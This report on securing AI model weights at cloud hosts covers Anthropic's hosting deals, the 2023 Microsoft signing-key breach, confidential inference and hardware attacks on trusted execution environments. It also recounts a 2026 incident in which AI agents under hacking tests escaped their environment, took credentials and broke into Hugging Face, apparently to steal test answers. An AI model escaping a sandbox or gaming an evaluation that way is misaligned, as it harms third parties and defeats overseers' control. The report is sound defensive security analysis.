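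Anthropic filed its own prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the arrangements with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, with a monthly rate of about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The newsletter thezvi quoted The Wall Street Journal's figures for most of the other hosts.

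| Host | Reported commitment | Relationship with Anthropic beyond hosting |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, with terms into 2029 | Develops competing models |
| Google | $111 billion | Develops competing models, owns shares, resells Claude |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, from May 2026 to April 2036 | Develops competing models, owns shares, resells Claude |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Develops competing models, offers Claude through Foundry |
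| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion together, until 2033 and 2034 | Smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips |

A contract for computing capacity does not prove that the host has the weights of Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic could use some of the machines for experiments with smaller models. But Anthropic would have little reason to spend so much on machines that it did not trust with its main products. The third-party clause in the 2025 standard would require Anthropic to document the protections at each new host that runs a model under ASL-3, but it does not seem to have published such a document for SpaceX.

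SpaceX also makes Habryka's scenario somewhat more likely. If the three companies in his 6% estimate were equally likely to make an attempt, and acted independently, a fourth company like them would raise the chance to about 8% a year. SpaceX might be more or less likely than the others to try. It competes directly with Anthropic, but it also stands to receive more than $37 billion a year from Anthropic, and could lose that income if anyone discovered a theft.

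Google and Amazon also have a financial reason to protect Claude's weights. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that they are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers at once. Their shares carry no ordinary votes, but a public leak of Claude would still reduce the value of their investment. If they secretly stole the weights to improve their own models, their investment might not lose value. Their shareholdings are therefore better evidence that they will guard the weights against outsiders than that they will never look at the weights themselves.

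Anthropic warned investors about its dependence on these companies. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and that major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. The article describes a commercial risk that a host might favour its own models in pricing, placement, integration with its other products or access to computing capacity, which could hurt Anthropic without anyone accessing the weights.

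Anthropic discussed theft in a different part of the filing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, hackers could obtain information about the company's models and other intellectual property, and the threat could come from states or from insiders with access to Anthropic's systems. The examples are a person who gets a job at Anthropic under a false identity and employees pressured into sharing secrets. Both involve Anthropic's own staff, which is how Habryka understood "insider", although a prospectus does not define the terms of a security policy. None of these press accounts mentions a warning that a host might take the weights, but they condense 93 pages of risks, so the prospectus may still contain one.

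## Breaches at hosting companies: Microsoft in 2023 and Hugging Face in 2026

Habryka and Anthropic's staff argued about whether a host might steal weights itself. Outsiders can also break into a host and take what it stores, so a developer that rents machines relies on the host to keep them out. Two breaches give some idea of how justified that reliance is. In 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government read email that Microsoft was hosting for US officials, and in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has reported that the intruders took AI weights in either case, so the breaches are evidence of how hosts fail but provide little evidence of how often weights leak from them.

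### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, the email service that Microsoft runs in its cloud for companies and governments. The mailboxes belonged to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

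When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's identity system issues a digitally signed token that the mail servers accept as proof of identity. Anyone with the signing key can make a token for any user. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for business or government accounts, but it did because of a flaw in the software that checked tokens. With the key and the flaw, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

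Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off. That year it stopped replacing its consumer keys altogether, after a major outage linked to the manual replacement process. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old.

The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security team saw unusual activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert the team had written, known as Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft. The alert depended on a log of who had opened which emails, and Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. An organisation with a cheaper licence would have had to rely on Microsoft to spot the intruder.

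Microsoft examined 46 possible explanations of how Storm-0558 had obtained the key, including theft by an insider when Microsoft created it. Nine months later, it still did not know how the group had got the key. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the group had probably found it in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the board in November. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. A developer judging Microsoft's security by its public statements would have had wrong information for six months.

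The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. In 2021 Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its network without detecting that Storm-0558 had already compromised the laptop. In January 2024, during the board's review, Microsoft disclosed that a second state's hackers had reached its corporate email, source code and internal systems.

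There is less public evidence about what Microsoft has changed since. It replaced the stolen key, and the board asked its chief executive to publish a plan with deadlines and to consider delaying new features until security had improved. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited the company with significant effort to improve basic security and mentioned its broad programme of such work, the Secure Future Initiative. He had little reason to flatter Microsoft, having sat on the board that harshly criticised it. But his remark is general and gives no way to measure the improvement. A developer that put weights on Microsoft's machines in 2026 would need newer, more specific evidence, such as how the company now stores and replaces its signing keys.

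The Storm-0558 case matters for model weights because a cloud company's identity system can control access to stored files as well as email. The board warned that a stolen signing key gives access to everything in the key's domain, which can be enormous. It described the flaw as affecting "certain applications, such as mail", and nothing suggests that anyone used this key to open files containing AI models. But a thief with a similar key for a storage service could read those files as though the developer had given permission, even if the developer restricted which of its own employees could open them.

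Six weeks is also long enough to steal weights slowly. A thief could move two terabytes in that time at about 0.55 megabytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections. To stop this, a limit on outgoing data like Anthropic's would have to be lower than that rate, or someone would have to add up the total over weeks.

The intrusion does not contradict Anthropic's 2025 claim, which excludes states that target the company and so presumably excludes a state that targeted Claude through Microsoft. But a developer that claims more, such as protection against the best-equipped intelligence services, cannot assume that its host is secure against them.

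### What OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores models and datasets for others, some of them private. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anybody had connected the agents with OpenAI. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, meaning passwords, keys and similar secrets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. In August OpenAI published a technical report that described the damage in more detail. The agents had obtained:

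- the ability to run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face;
- administrator-level access to at least one cluster, a group of machines that work together;
- credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system;
- four private repositories of the company's code;
- some rows from private datasets and some private archives, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account.

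It took the agents less than 13 hours to get from one worker to high-level access across several clusters.

Neither company reported that the agents had copied a private model or its weights. Hugging Face's first disclosure said only that there was no evidence of tampering with public models, which left open whether private ones had been copied. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, went further. It reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test or an earlier one called CyberGym, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

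There is fairly good evidence that no private weights got out. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs the agents had left on an outside machine, and OpenAI investigated the same events from its own records. But both companies would prefer the damage to look small, and Hugging Face could count only the actions it could recover.

It is weaker evidence that private weights were well protected. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, but a thief with the same access might have looked for models. Neither company seems to have said whether the stolen credentials would have given access to the storage that holds private models. If so, the weights stayed safe because the intruders were not looking for them.

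Hugging Face did better than Microsoft at noticing the intruder. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, found the agents, and its staff shut them out within a few days. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so alerts may previously have taken longer to reach anyone.

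### Who was responsible for what failed

Cloud companies and their customers usually divide security work under the shared responsibility model. The host secures the buildings, machines and network, and the software that keeps customers separate from one another. The customer secures its own configuration, including passwords, the list of people with access, and the settings that determine what anyone on the internet can reach. The division depends on the service. A company that rents a bare machine has to keep the operating system up to date, while one that uses a finished email service has little to secure besides its accounts.

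The security failure at Modal, a third company in the OpenAI incident, was on the customer's side. Modal rents computing power to software developers. OpenAI's agents took over a program that a Modal customer was running and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the customer had set up an interface through which anybody on the internet could run code. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, said the platform itself "wasn't compromised". Modal had an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its investigation. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind CyberGym, also thought that whoever set up the program had not done so securely.

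| Case | What failed on the host's side | What failed on the customer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Microsoft lost a signing key, accepted it for accounts it should not have opened, and missed the intrusion | Nothing known; a customer discovered the intrusion |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Flaws in the processing of datasets let the agents in, and they could then reach other systems | Some users had left their credentials in public view, and the agents used them |
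| Modal, 2026 | Nothing known | A customer left an interface open to anyone |

The State Department could not have prevented the Microsoft intrusion by configuring its accounts better. The failure at Hugging Face was also mostly the host's, although the agents exploited users' mistakes. Modal, by contrast, seems to have met its responsibilities as a host, and its other customers were unaffected.

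A developer that keeps weights with a host can collect good evidence about its own half of the security by checking its settings and hiring people to attack them, but it depends on the host for the other half. It may depend on the host even for its own half, because customers can watch for intruders only if they get the necessary logs. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs by default and at no extra charge.

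This division of responsibility is harder to apply when the developer has sent a copy of the weights to someone else. Suppose a Mistral customer receives a model, runs it on rented machines and leaves those machines open to the internet, as Modal's customer did. Mistral would lose its weights through the customer's carelessness, even though the host had done its job. The shared responsibility model gives Mistral no role, so Mistral would have to rely on its contract with the customer.

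### Amazon's claim about its own staff

Amazon said that it had designed Nitro, the hardware and software underneath its computer-rental service EC2, without any mechanism for its staff to access customers' data. It made the claim in a company statement, republished as Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, and added that no other cloud company had done this when Nitro launched in 2017. Amazon has paid an outside firm to examine the claim about staff access. If that claim is right, an Amazon administrator cannot log in to a machine that is running a model and copy the weights from its memory.

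Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security company, in the last quarter of 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as a review of Nitro's architecture that focused on specific claims Amazon had made. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, quoted the result: "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps" that would undermine those claims. One claim was that no AWS employee has any way to log in to the host, the machine that runs customers' programs.

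The words "as a matter of design" limit what the review can support. An architecture review examines how a system is supposed to work, so it can establish that the design contains no login for staff, but not that every machine in Amazon's data centres matches the design or that the software has no flaw that would let somebody in. Microsoft's consumer keys were also not supposed to open government mailboxes, and a reviewer who looked only at the intended separation between the two kinds of account might have approved it.

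A claim about logins also does not cover someone who opens the machine and attaches equipment to it. This is closer to what Habryka had in mind when he wrote about espionage teams with an executive's support. Amazon writes and updates Nitro's software, so customers have to trust that a future version will not contain a way in. Trusted execution environments are partly an attempt to let customers check such things themselves.

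Amazon chose which claims to have reviewed and paid for the review, which is normal in the security industry but gives the reviewer less freedom than an investigator like the Cyber Safety Review Board had. NCC Group's *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (2023), the French edition of the report, disclaims responsibility for errors and omissions, as is also standard. The review is more than three years old and covers only Amazon, so it doesn't support trusting Google, Microsoft or SpaceX.

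Even so, the review makes Amazon's claim more credible than an unsupported statement that its staff are honest. A developer can reasonably cite the review as evidence that customers' data is protected from one important threat, a curious or bribed administrator using ordinary tools. To argue that the data is also protected from a determined team inside Amazon, the developer would need evidence about physical access and about who can change the software.

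### Would a developer do better alone?

The main argument for leaving weights with a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies, is that it can spread the cost of guards, security engineers and specially designed machines over a huge number of customers, while a developer would have to pay for everything itself. RAND saw the same advantage for small organisations. After the Microsoft intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft and the other providers to improve the cloud, and did not advise customers to leave it.

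The argument against relying on cloud hosts is that a host with many customers is worth more effort to attack. The board described clouds as high-value targets because an intruder who compromises one can quickly reach its customers' data. Storm-0558 seems to have known this for a long time. Researchers have followed it for more than 20 years and link it to the 2009 break-in at Google and the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, which supplied login devices to tens of millions of people.

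A host's better defences can offset the extra attackers it attracts, but only if they are good enough. In an invented example, a developer with its own data centre faces five serious attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A host that is ten times as hard to break into cuts the chance per attempt to 0.2%, but faces 50 attempts a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%, so moving to the host would barely reduce the developer's risk.

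This calculation assumes that every successful attack on the host leads to theft of the weights, which is too pessimistic. Storm-0558 could have opened nearly any mailbox but chose a few hundred, and OpenAI's agents accessed the datasets of at most five customers. If only one in five successful attacks on the host reached the weights, the risk of theft through the host would fall to about 2% a year. The risk might not fall much for a famous model, because its weights would be among the first things an intruder looked for.

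The other objection is that customers cannot inspect a host's defences, whereas a developer could inspect those of its own data centre. The board noted that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws in their systems when customers do not need to do anything to fix them. A customer therefore cannot tell whether a host has had few serious flaws or has not disclosed them.

However, a company that can monitor its systems may still fail to act on what it finds. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, other staff found that the agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and made changes, and similar tests resumed two days later. OpenAI is one of the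 most advanced developers and has strong reasons to watch its own models closely, and some of these systems ran in a public cloud anyway. A less experienced company that built its own data centre to avoid relying on a host might well be worse off.

After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the model mainly responsible and of closely related models into restricted storage, and removed the copies from their original research locations. This gives an intruder fewer places to look, and a developer can do it whether or not it uses a host.

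Against most of the attackers in a claim like Anthropic's, such as criminal gangs and activists, a well-run large host is probably safer than what a developer could build alone. This is less clear for intelligence services, which are willing to spend years attacking a host and have the most to gain from what it stores. The answer also depends heavily on the host, since the board found that other providers had controls Microsoft lacked. The general reputation of large clouds is therefore not evidence that any one of them is secure, and a developer that spreads its model over several, as Anthropic has, needs separate evidence for each.

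## Running weights on machines whose owner cannot read them

Encryption protects weights in storage but not while the model runs, because methods of calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models. Some machine in the host's building therefore holds a readable copy. In confidential inference (inference means running a trained model), the host supplies that machine but cannot see into the part of its memory that holds the weights. If this works, a developer no longer has to rely on the host's staff being honest or on the host keeping intruders out.

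*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out the design in detail, but it presents principles rather than describing a working system.

### From the encrypted file to the running model

The design combines a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep the machine's operator out, with attestation. It works roughly as follows.

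1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems and puts the encrypted file in the host's ordinary storage.
2. The host starts a small program, the loader, inside a trusted execution environment on one of its machines. Nothing else on the machine can read the loader's memory, not even the operating system, and the usual debugging tools do not work there.
3. The hardware computes a hash of the loader and of the software beneath it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The hardware puts these fingerprints into an attestation report, along with a public key that the loader has just created, and signs the report.
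4. The loader sends the report to a key service, which holds the key to the weights. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the loader that the developer approved.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this loader can open it, and sends it back.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and returns only the model's answers.

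The host carries all these messages but cannot read the key or the weights. If the host swapped in a loader that secretly copied the weights, the fingerprints would be different and the key service would not send the key. The loader contains no secrets of its own, so the developer can let anyone inspect it.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

Whoever controls the key service can decrypt the weights without breaking into the trusted execution environment. The most convenient choice is the key service that the host already sells, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that using it breaks the assurance that the host cannot read the weights, because the host could bypass the rules on who gets the key. Using the host's service also exposes the weights to anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account there and changes those rules. If the host kept both the encrypted file and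 its key, a break-in like the one at Microsoft in 2023 might give the attacker both.

A developer can run the key service on its own machines instead. The host then has no control over the service, but the developer has to secure its connection to the host and check attestation reports correctly, both of which are difficult to engineer. The service can also run inside the trusted execution environment, so the key never leaves it. According to the paper, RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. It is awkward in some of today's environments because they have no permanent storage for a key.

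Whoever writes the loader must be trusted too, because a program that can decrypt the weights could also leak them. The developer can read the loader's source code, but the machine runs a compiled version, and whoever compiles it, such as the host, could add a way to copy the weights. (Ken Thompson's lecture on compilers described the same danger.) A reproducible build solves this problem by always turning the same source code into exactly the same file, so each party can build the loader and compare the results.

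Old loaders are a further risk. If the developer replaces a flawed loader but forgets to update the key service, the old version still passes the check, and an attacker can run it and use the flaw to reach the weights.

Attestation also relies on the hardware's maker to keep its signing keys secret, and on the hardware to take the fingerprints correctly. The maker is often Intel, AMD or Nvidia, but it can be the host. The paper lists Amazon's Nitro among the technologies that provide the isolation, and a developer that relies on Nitro still has to trust Amazon's engineers.

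### The gap at the accelerators

A large model runs mostly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors, rather than on the main processor, so the weights have to reach the accelerators. Some accelerators have their own trusted execution environment. They receive encrypted weights, decrypt them in private memory and produce their own attestation reports. The paper gives Nvidia's H100 as an example.

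For accelerators without this protection, the developer can attach the chip to the protected area of the main processor, so that nothing else on the machine may use it. The weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach "is not airtight". In June 2025, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the paper, urged chip designers who had not yet added such protection to do so.

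The largest models run on many accelerators, which constantly exchange parts of the calculation. The paper does not cover the security of the connections between them. A developer that uses the design for such a model therefore needs a separate argument that these connections are secure.

Native protection is hard for outsiders to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study of Nvidia's version, found that customers can turn it on without changing their programs, but that it depends on a proprietary, highly complex system that is difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how the system's parts fitted together before they could examine its security. A developer can learn from Nvidia that its chips have the protection, but will find it harder to get an independent opinion on how well it works.

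The design also protects the weights only while the model is running. Training usually leaves a readable copy on the developer's systems, and there may be backups, so those copies need separate protection. Even the encrypted file is worth guarding, because a thief could keep it for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

### What replaces the assumption that the host is honest

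Without confidential inference, an argument that the weights are safe from a host needs the premise that the host and its staff will not take them. Confidential inference replaces that premise with several narrower ones.

| Premise | Evidence a reader could ask for |
|---|---|
| The hardware keeps the host out of the protected memory | The published design; independent attempts to break it |
| Nobody can forge an attestation report | The same, and how the maker guards its signing keys |
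| The key service sends the key only to an approved loader | Who runs the service, who can change its rules, its logs |
| The loader does not leak the weights | The source code and a reproducible build |
| The accelerators and their connections are protected too | A list of the chips that run the model at each host |
| No readable copy exists elsewhere | An inventory of copies, including backups |

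This is an improvement, because outsiders can test most of these premises. Researchers can buy a server and attack it, whereas nobody can test whether a cloud company's executives would approve a theft. But the argument now fails if any one of the premises is false.

The chance that a host steals the weights in a given year is q × f, where q is the chance that it tries and f is the chance that it gets past the protections if it does. In an invented example, q is 2% and an attempt on an ordinary machine would certainly succeed, so the risk is 2%. Confidential inference that stops nine attempts out of ten reduces the risk to 0.2%. If the protections turn out to be worthless, the risk is 2%, the same as without them.

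The developer can lose a great deal by relying on these protections. Suppose it decides that, with them in place, it can use ten hosts it trusts less, each with a 5% chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. If the protections stop nine attempts in ten and the hosts act independently, the chance of at least one theft is about 5% a year. If somebody then finds a flaw in a chip that all ten hosts use, the chance rises to about 40%, because the same flaw can defeat the protections at every host.

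### Three physical attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks on the hardware assumptions. Each requires an attacker who can open the server and fit a small device inside.

A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium published the Battering RAM attack, which worked on both Intel and AMD servers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue in the United States published WireTap, then extended it from servers with DDR4 memory to newer ones with DDR5, as TEE.fail. Together, the attacks targeted Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others).

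| Attack | Protections broken | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys for signing Intel attestation reports; a program's secret key on an AMD machine |

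The low prices matter because people who relied on this hardware had often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive instruments. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and concluded in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could do the same. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* likewise describes an attack that used readily available second-hand electronics.

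TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three to AI. It worked on recent processors, including machines that Intel's attestation system rated as up to date. The researchers could use the keys they extracted to sign a false report for a machine with no protection.

The researchers could also pass Nvidia's attestation without breaking Nvidia's chip. They presented a genuine report from a graphics processor in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without any protection. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, they explained that Nvidia's scheme bases its trust on the protected virtual machine on the main processor. Once they could forge that virtual machine's report, the graphics processor's report no longer proved where the work was being done.

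In confidential inference, a forged report would pass the key service's check. The service would then send the weights' key to a machine whose owner could read everything on it. A host already has the encrypted file, so it could use the key to decrypt the weights. A signing key from one machine would be enough to request the weights' key, so the host would not have to attack every machine that runs the model. A developer could limit the damage by having the key service accept reports only from particular processors, but this would not help if the host owned those processors too.

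Nobody has shown this with a commercial model. The researchers demonstrated TEE.fail on blockchain services, a tool for running programming notebooks and a chat program for language models. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance if such attacks can go unnoticed, and KU Leuven says that one of them, Battering RAM, leaves no trace.

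### What Intel and AMD exclude

Both companies answered that they had never claimed their products would stop these attacks. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, as it had stated in a technical paper in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Newer Intel processors have an optional mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (2025) extended WireTap to DDR5 memory, and Intel did not change its position.

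AMD also said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that Battering RAM was outside its published threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist, and that it planned no countermeasures. It said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

The companies sometimes fix problems they have excluded from their threat models. Both released software fixes after an earlier attack by the KU Leuven team in 2024. In December 2025 AMD released updates against a different attack that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra layer of defence against something outside the threat model. A developer therefore can't count on protection against excluded attacks, although the companies may provide some.

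TEE.fail will be harder to fix. Intel indicated to the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The weakness came from Intel's decision to use weaker memory encryption on servers so that SGX could support up to a terabyte of memory, which suits large models. An earlier form of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes. Even the smallest compressed copy of Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in 2024, would have been about 50 times too large for that version.

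### When the attacker owns the building

The exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for many customers. A hospital that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company mostly fears hackers and other tenants, and the company's guards keep both away from the hardware. The exclusion matters much more to a developer that fears the cloud company itself, because executives who control a data centre can arrange for somebody to open a server. The dispute over Anthropic's hosts centred on this attack.

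Such a developer cannot cite Intel's or AMD's guarantee against that attacker, because the guarantee holds only if someone else protects the building. The developer has to replace the premise "the hardware isolates the weights" with "the hardware isolates the weights from anyone who does not open the machine, and nobody at the host will open it". The argument then depends again on the host's honesty, which confidential inference was supposed to make irrelevant. Chuang and colleagues advised users that they "must ensure they trust their cloud".

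Most of the proposed remedies check where a processor is or who controls it. After TEE.fail, some services began to verify a processor's location, so that users could tell a machine in a secure cloud data centre from one in a stranger's house. Others planned to accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. Intel similarly advised anyone relying on a platform to understand its physical protection, and said the owner can use certificates to show which platforms it controls. These checks help against an outsider with a forged report, but not against the owner of the secure data centre, who would pass them all.

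For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires the trusted execution environment to include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say that the ones they sell for servers do not offer this, or offer it only in part. A developer that put its weights on such machines could therefore not claim either level based on the processor alone. It would also need protection such as sealed cages guarded by its own staff, or hardware that destroys its keys when somebody opens it.

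Confidential inference would still reduce the number of people who could take the weights. On an ordinary machine, a curious administrator or a hacker with an administrator's password might copy them from memory remotely. A thief targeting a protected machine has to get into a guarded building, open the right server and avoid notice. KU Leuven named maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible routes to that physical access. Both are realistic, but the criminal gangs and activists who make up most of the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 claim would find either route difficult.

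That benefit depends on the protection stopping attackers who never touch the machine, and it doesn't always stop them. In 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Tom's Hardware, it gave a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and let the host forge attestation reports. It needed no physical access and succeeded every time. The attacker must control the host's machine. A dishonest administrator would have that control, and a hacker who had taken over the administrator's account might too.

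Fabricked is a worse failure than TEE.fail in one respect, because SEV-SNP is meant to keep host software out of protected memory, while its guarantee expressly excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Fabricked may be easier to address, since a manufacturer can sometimes correct such flaws with an update. However, an update protects the weights only if the host installs it and the key service rejects machines without it.

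| Attacker at the host | Ordinary machine | Confidential inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker who copies files from storage | Gets the weights if the host also holds the key | Gets only the encrypted file, if the key is kept elsewhere |
| Administrator working remotely | May be able to copy the weights from memory | Needs a flaw such as Fabricked |
| Technician who can open a server | May be able to copy the weights from memory | Needs a physical attack, which the makers do not promise to stop |
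| Executive who controls the site and the staff | Can order either | Can order either, and can arrange the time and privacy for it |

### How far developers have got

In June 2025 Anthropic was working on its own system, which would keep most of the software that runs Claude outside the protected area, so that engineers could change it often without endangering the weights. A small loader on a separate virtual machine would hold the decrypted weights. It would accept only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which would ensure that several engineers had reviewed the code. Anthropic was also considering limiting how fast data could leave these machines and requiring a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests, before the model could run.

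The plan still required trusting the host, because the loader's isolation came from the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, and the host runs that software. Anthropic wanted encrypted memory that would shut out a malicious hypervisor and some physical attacks, but the technology for sharing such memory with accelerators was not yet well established. In the meantime, it wrote, it would "rely on our compute providers" for the security of the building and the hypervisor. A host's executives control both, so the system as described that June would not have protected the weights from the people Habryka was worried about.

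Anthropic called the work on confidential inference early and said it was too soon to predict the results. Five months later, Jason Clinton did not mention confidential inference in his public reply to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. In these statements, neither Anthropic nor Clinton claimed that Claude runs this way at every host Anthropic uses.

Companies already sell the same technology to protect customers' data rather than model weights. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the service's aim as keeping prompts and responses private even from the infrastructure's operator. The model runs in a protected virtual machine, such as one based on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a separate attestation service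 run by Intel checks the machine before the customer sends any data. Google Cloud has published software that lets a customer's program encrypt its prompts so that only a server with a valid attestation can read them.

These products show that the method works well enough to sell, at least for some models, but they are only indirect evidence that it protects weights. A virtual machine that hides a customer's prompts from the host should also hide the model that processes them. However, a company that promises private prompts has not promised to keep its weights encrypted in storage or to keep the key away from the host. The products also depend on the processors that TEE.fail and Fabricked attacked. A customer might accept that risk for its own prompts, which are valuable mainly to itself, but attackers would have reason to put much more effort into stealing the weights of a leading model.

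The hardest case for the method is when the weights run in a customer's own building. Google offers its Gemini models on customers' own servers through Google Distributed Cloud, and OpenAI has placed a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The site's owner is then both the host and the customer. It physically controls the machines and has a direct interest in the model, so the exclusion of physical attacks matters more for it than for anyone else.

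The two sites still need different arguments. Google cannot assume that every company that buys Gemini guards its server room well, so a claim that those copies are secure would have to rest on the hardware, on who holds the keys and on Google's right to inspect. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and has some of the strictest physical security in the United States, which is good evidence that criminals and foreign agents would struggle to reach the machines. That security does not show whether the laboratory itself could read the weights, and OpenAI would have to say whether it counts the American government among the attackers it means to keep out.

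The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70% confidence, that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services of this kind by mid-2027. The essay points out that the same protections would cover users' questions and the weights, so a thief would have to break the protections on users' questions to get the weights. Developers have a commercial reason to build these protections, because customers will pay for privacy. However, a single flaw would expose both the questions and the weights.

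## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: access through a vendor without a copy

In April 2026 a few outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its skill at hacking. They reached it through the systems of a company that worked for Anthropic. Nobody has reported that they obtained the weights, so the case differs from the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, but it shows how outsiders can gain access to a model through a supplier even if the supplier holds no copy.

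### How the group got in

According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April along with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that 40 companies were selected, including Microsoft, Apple and Google.

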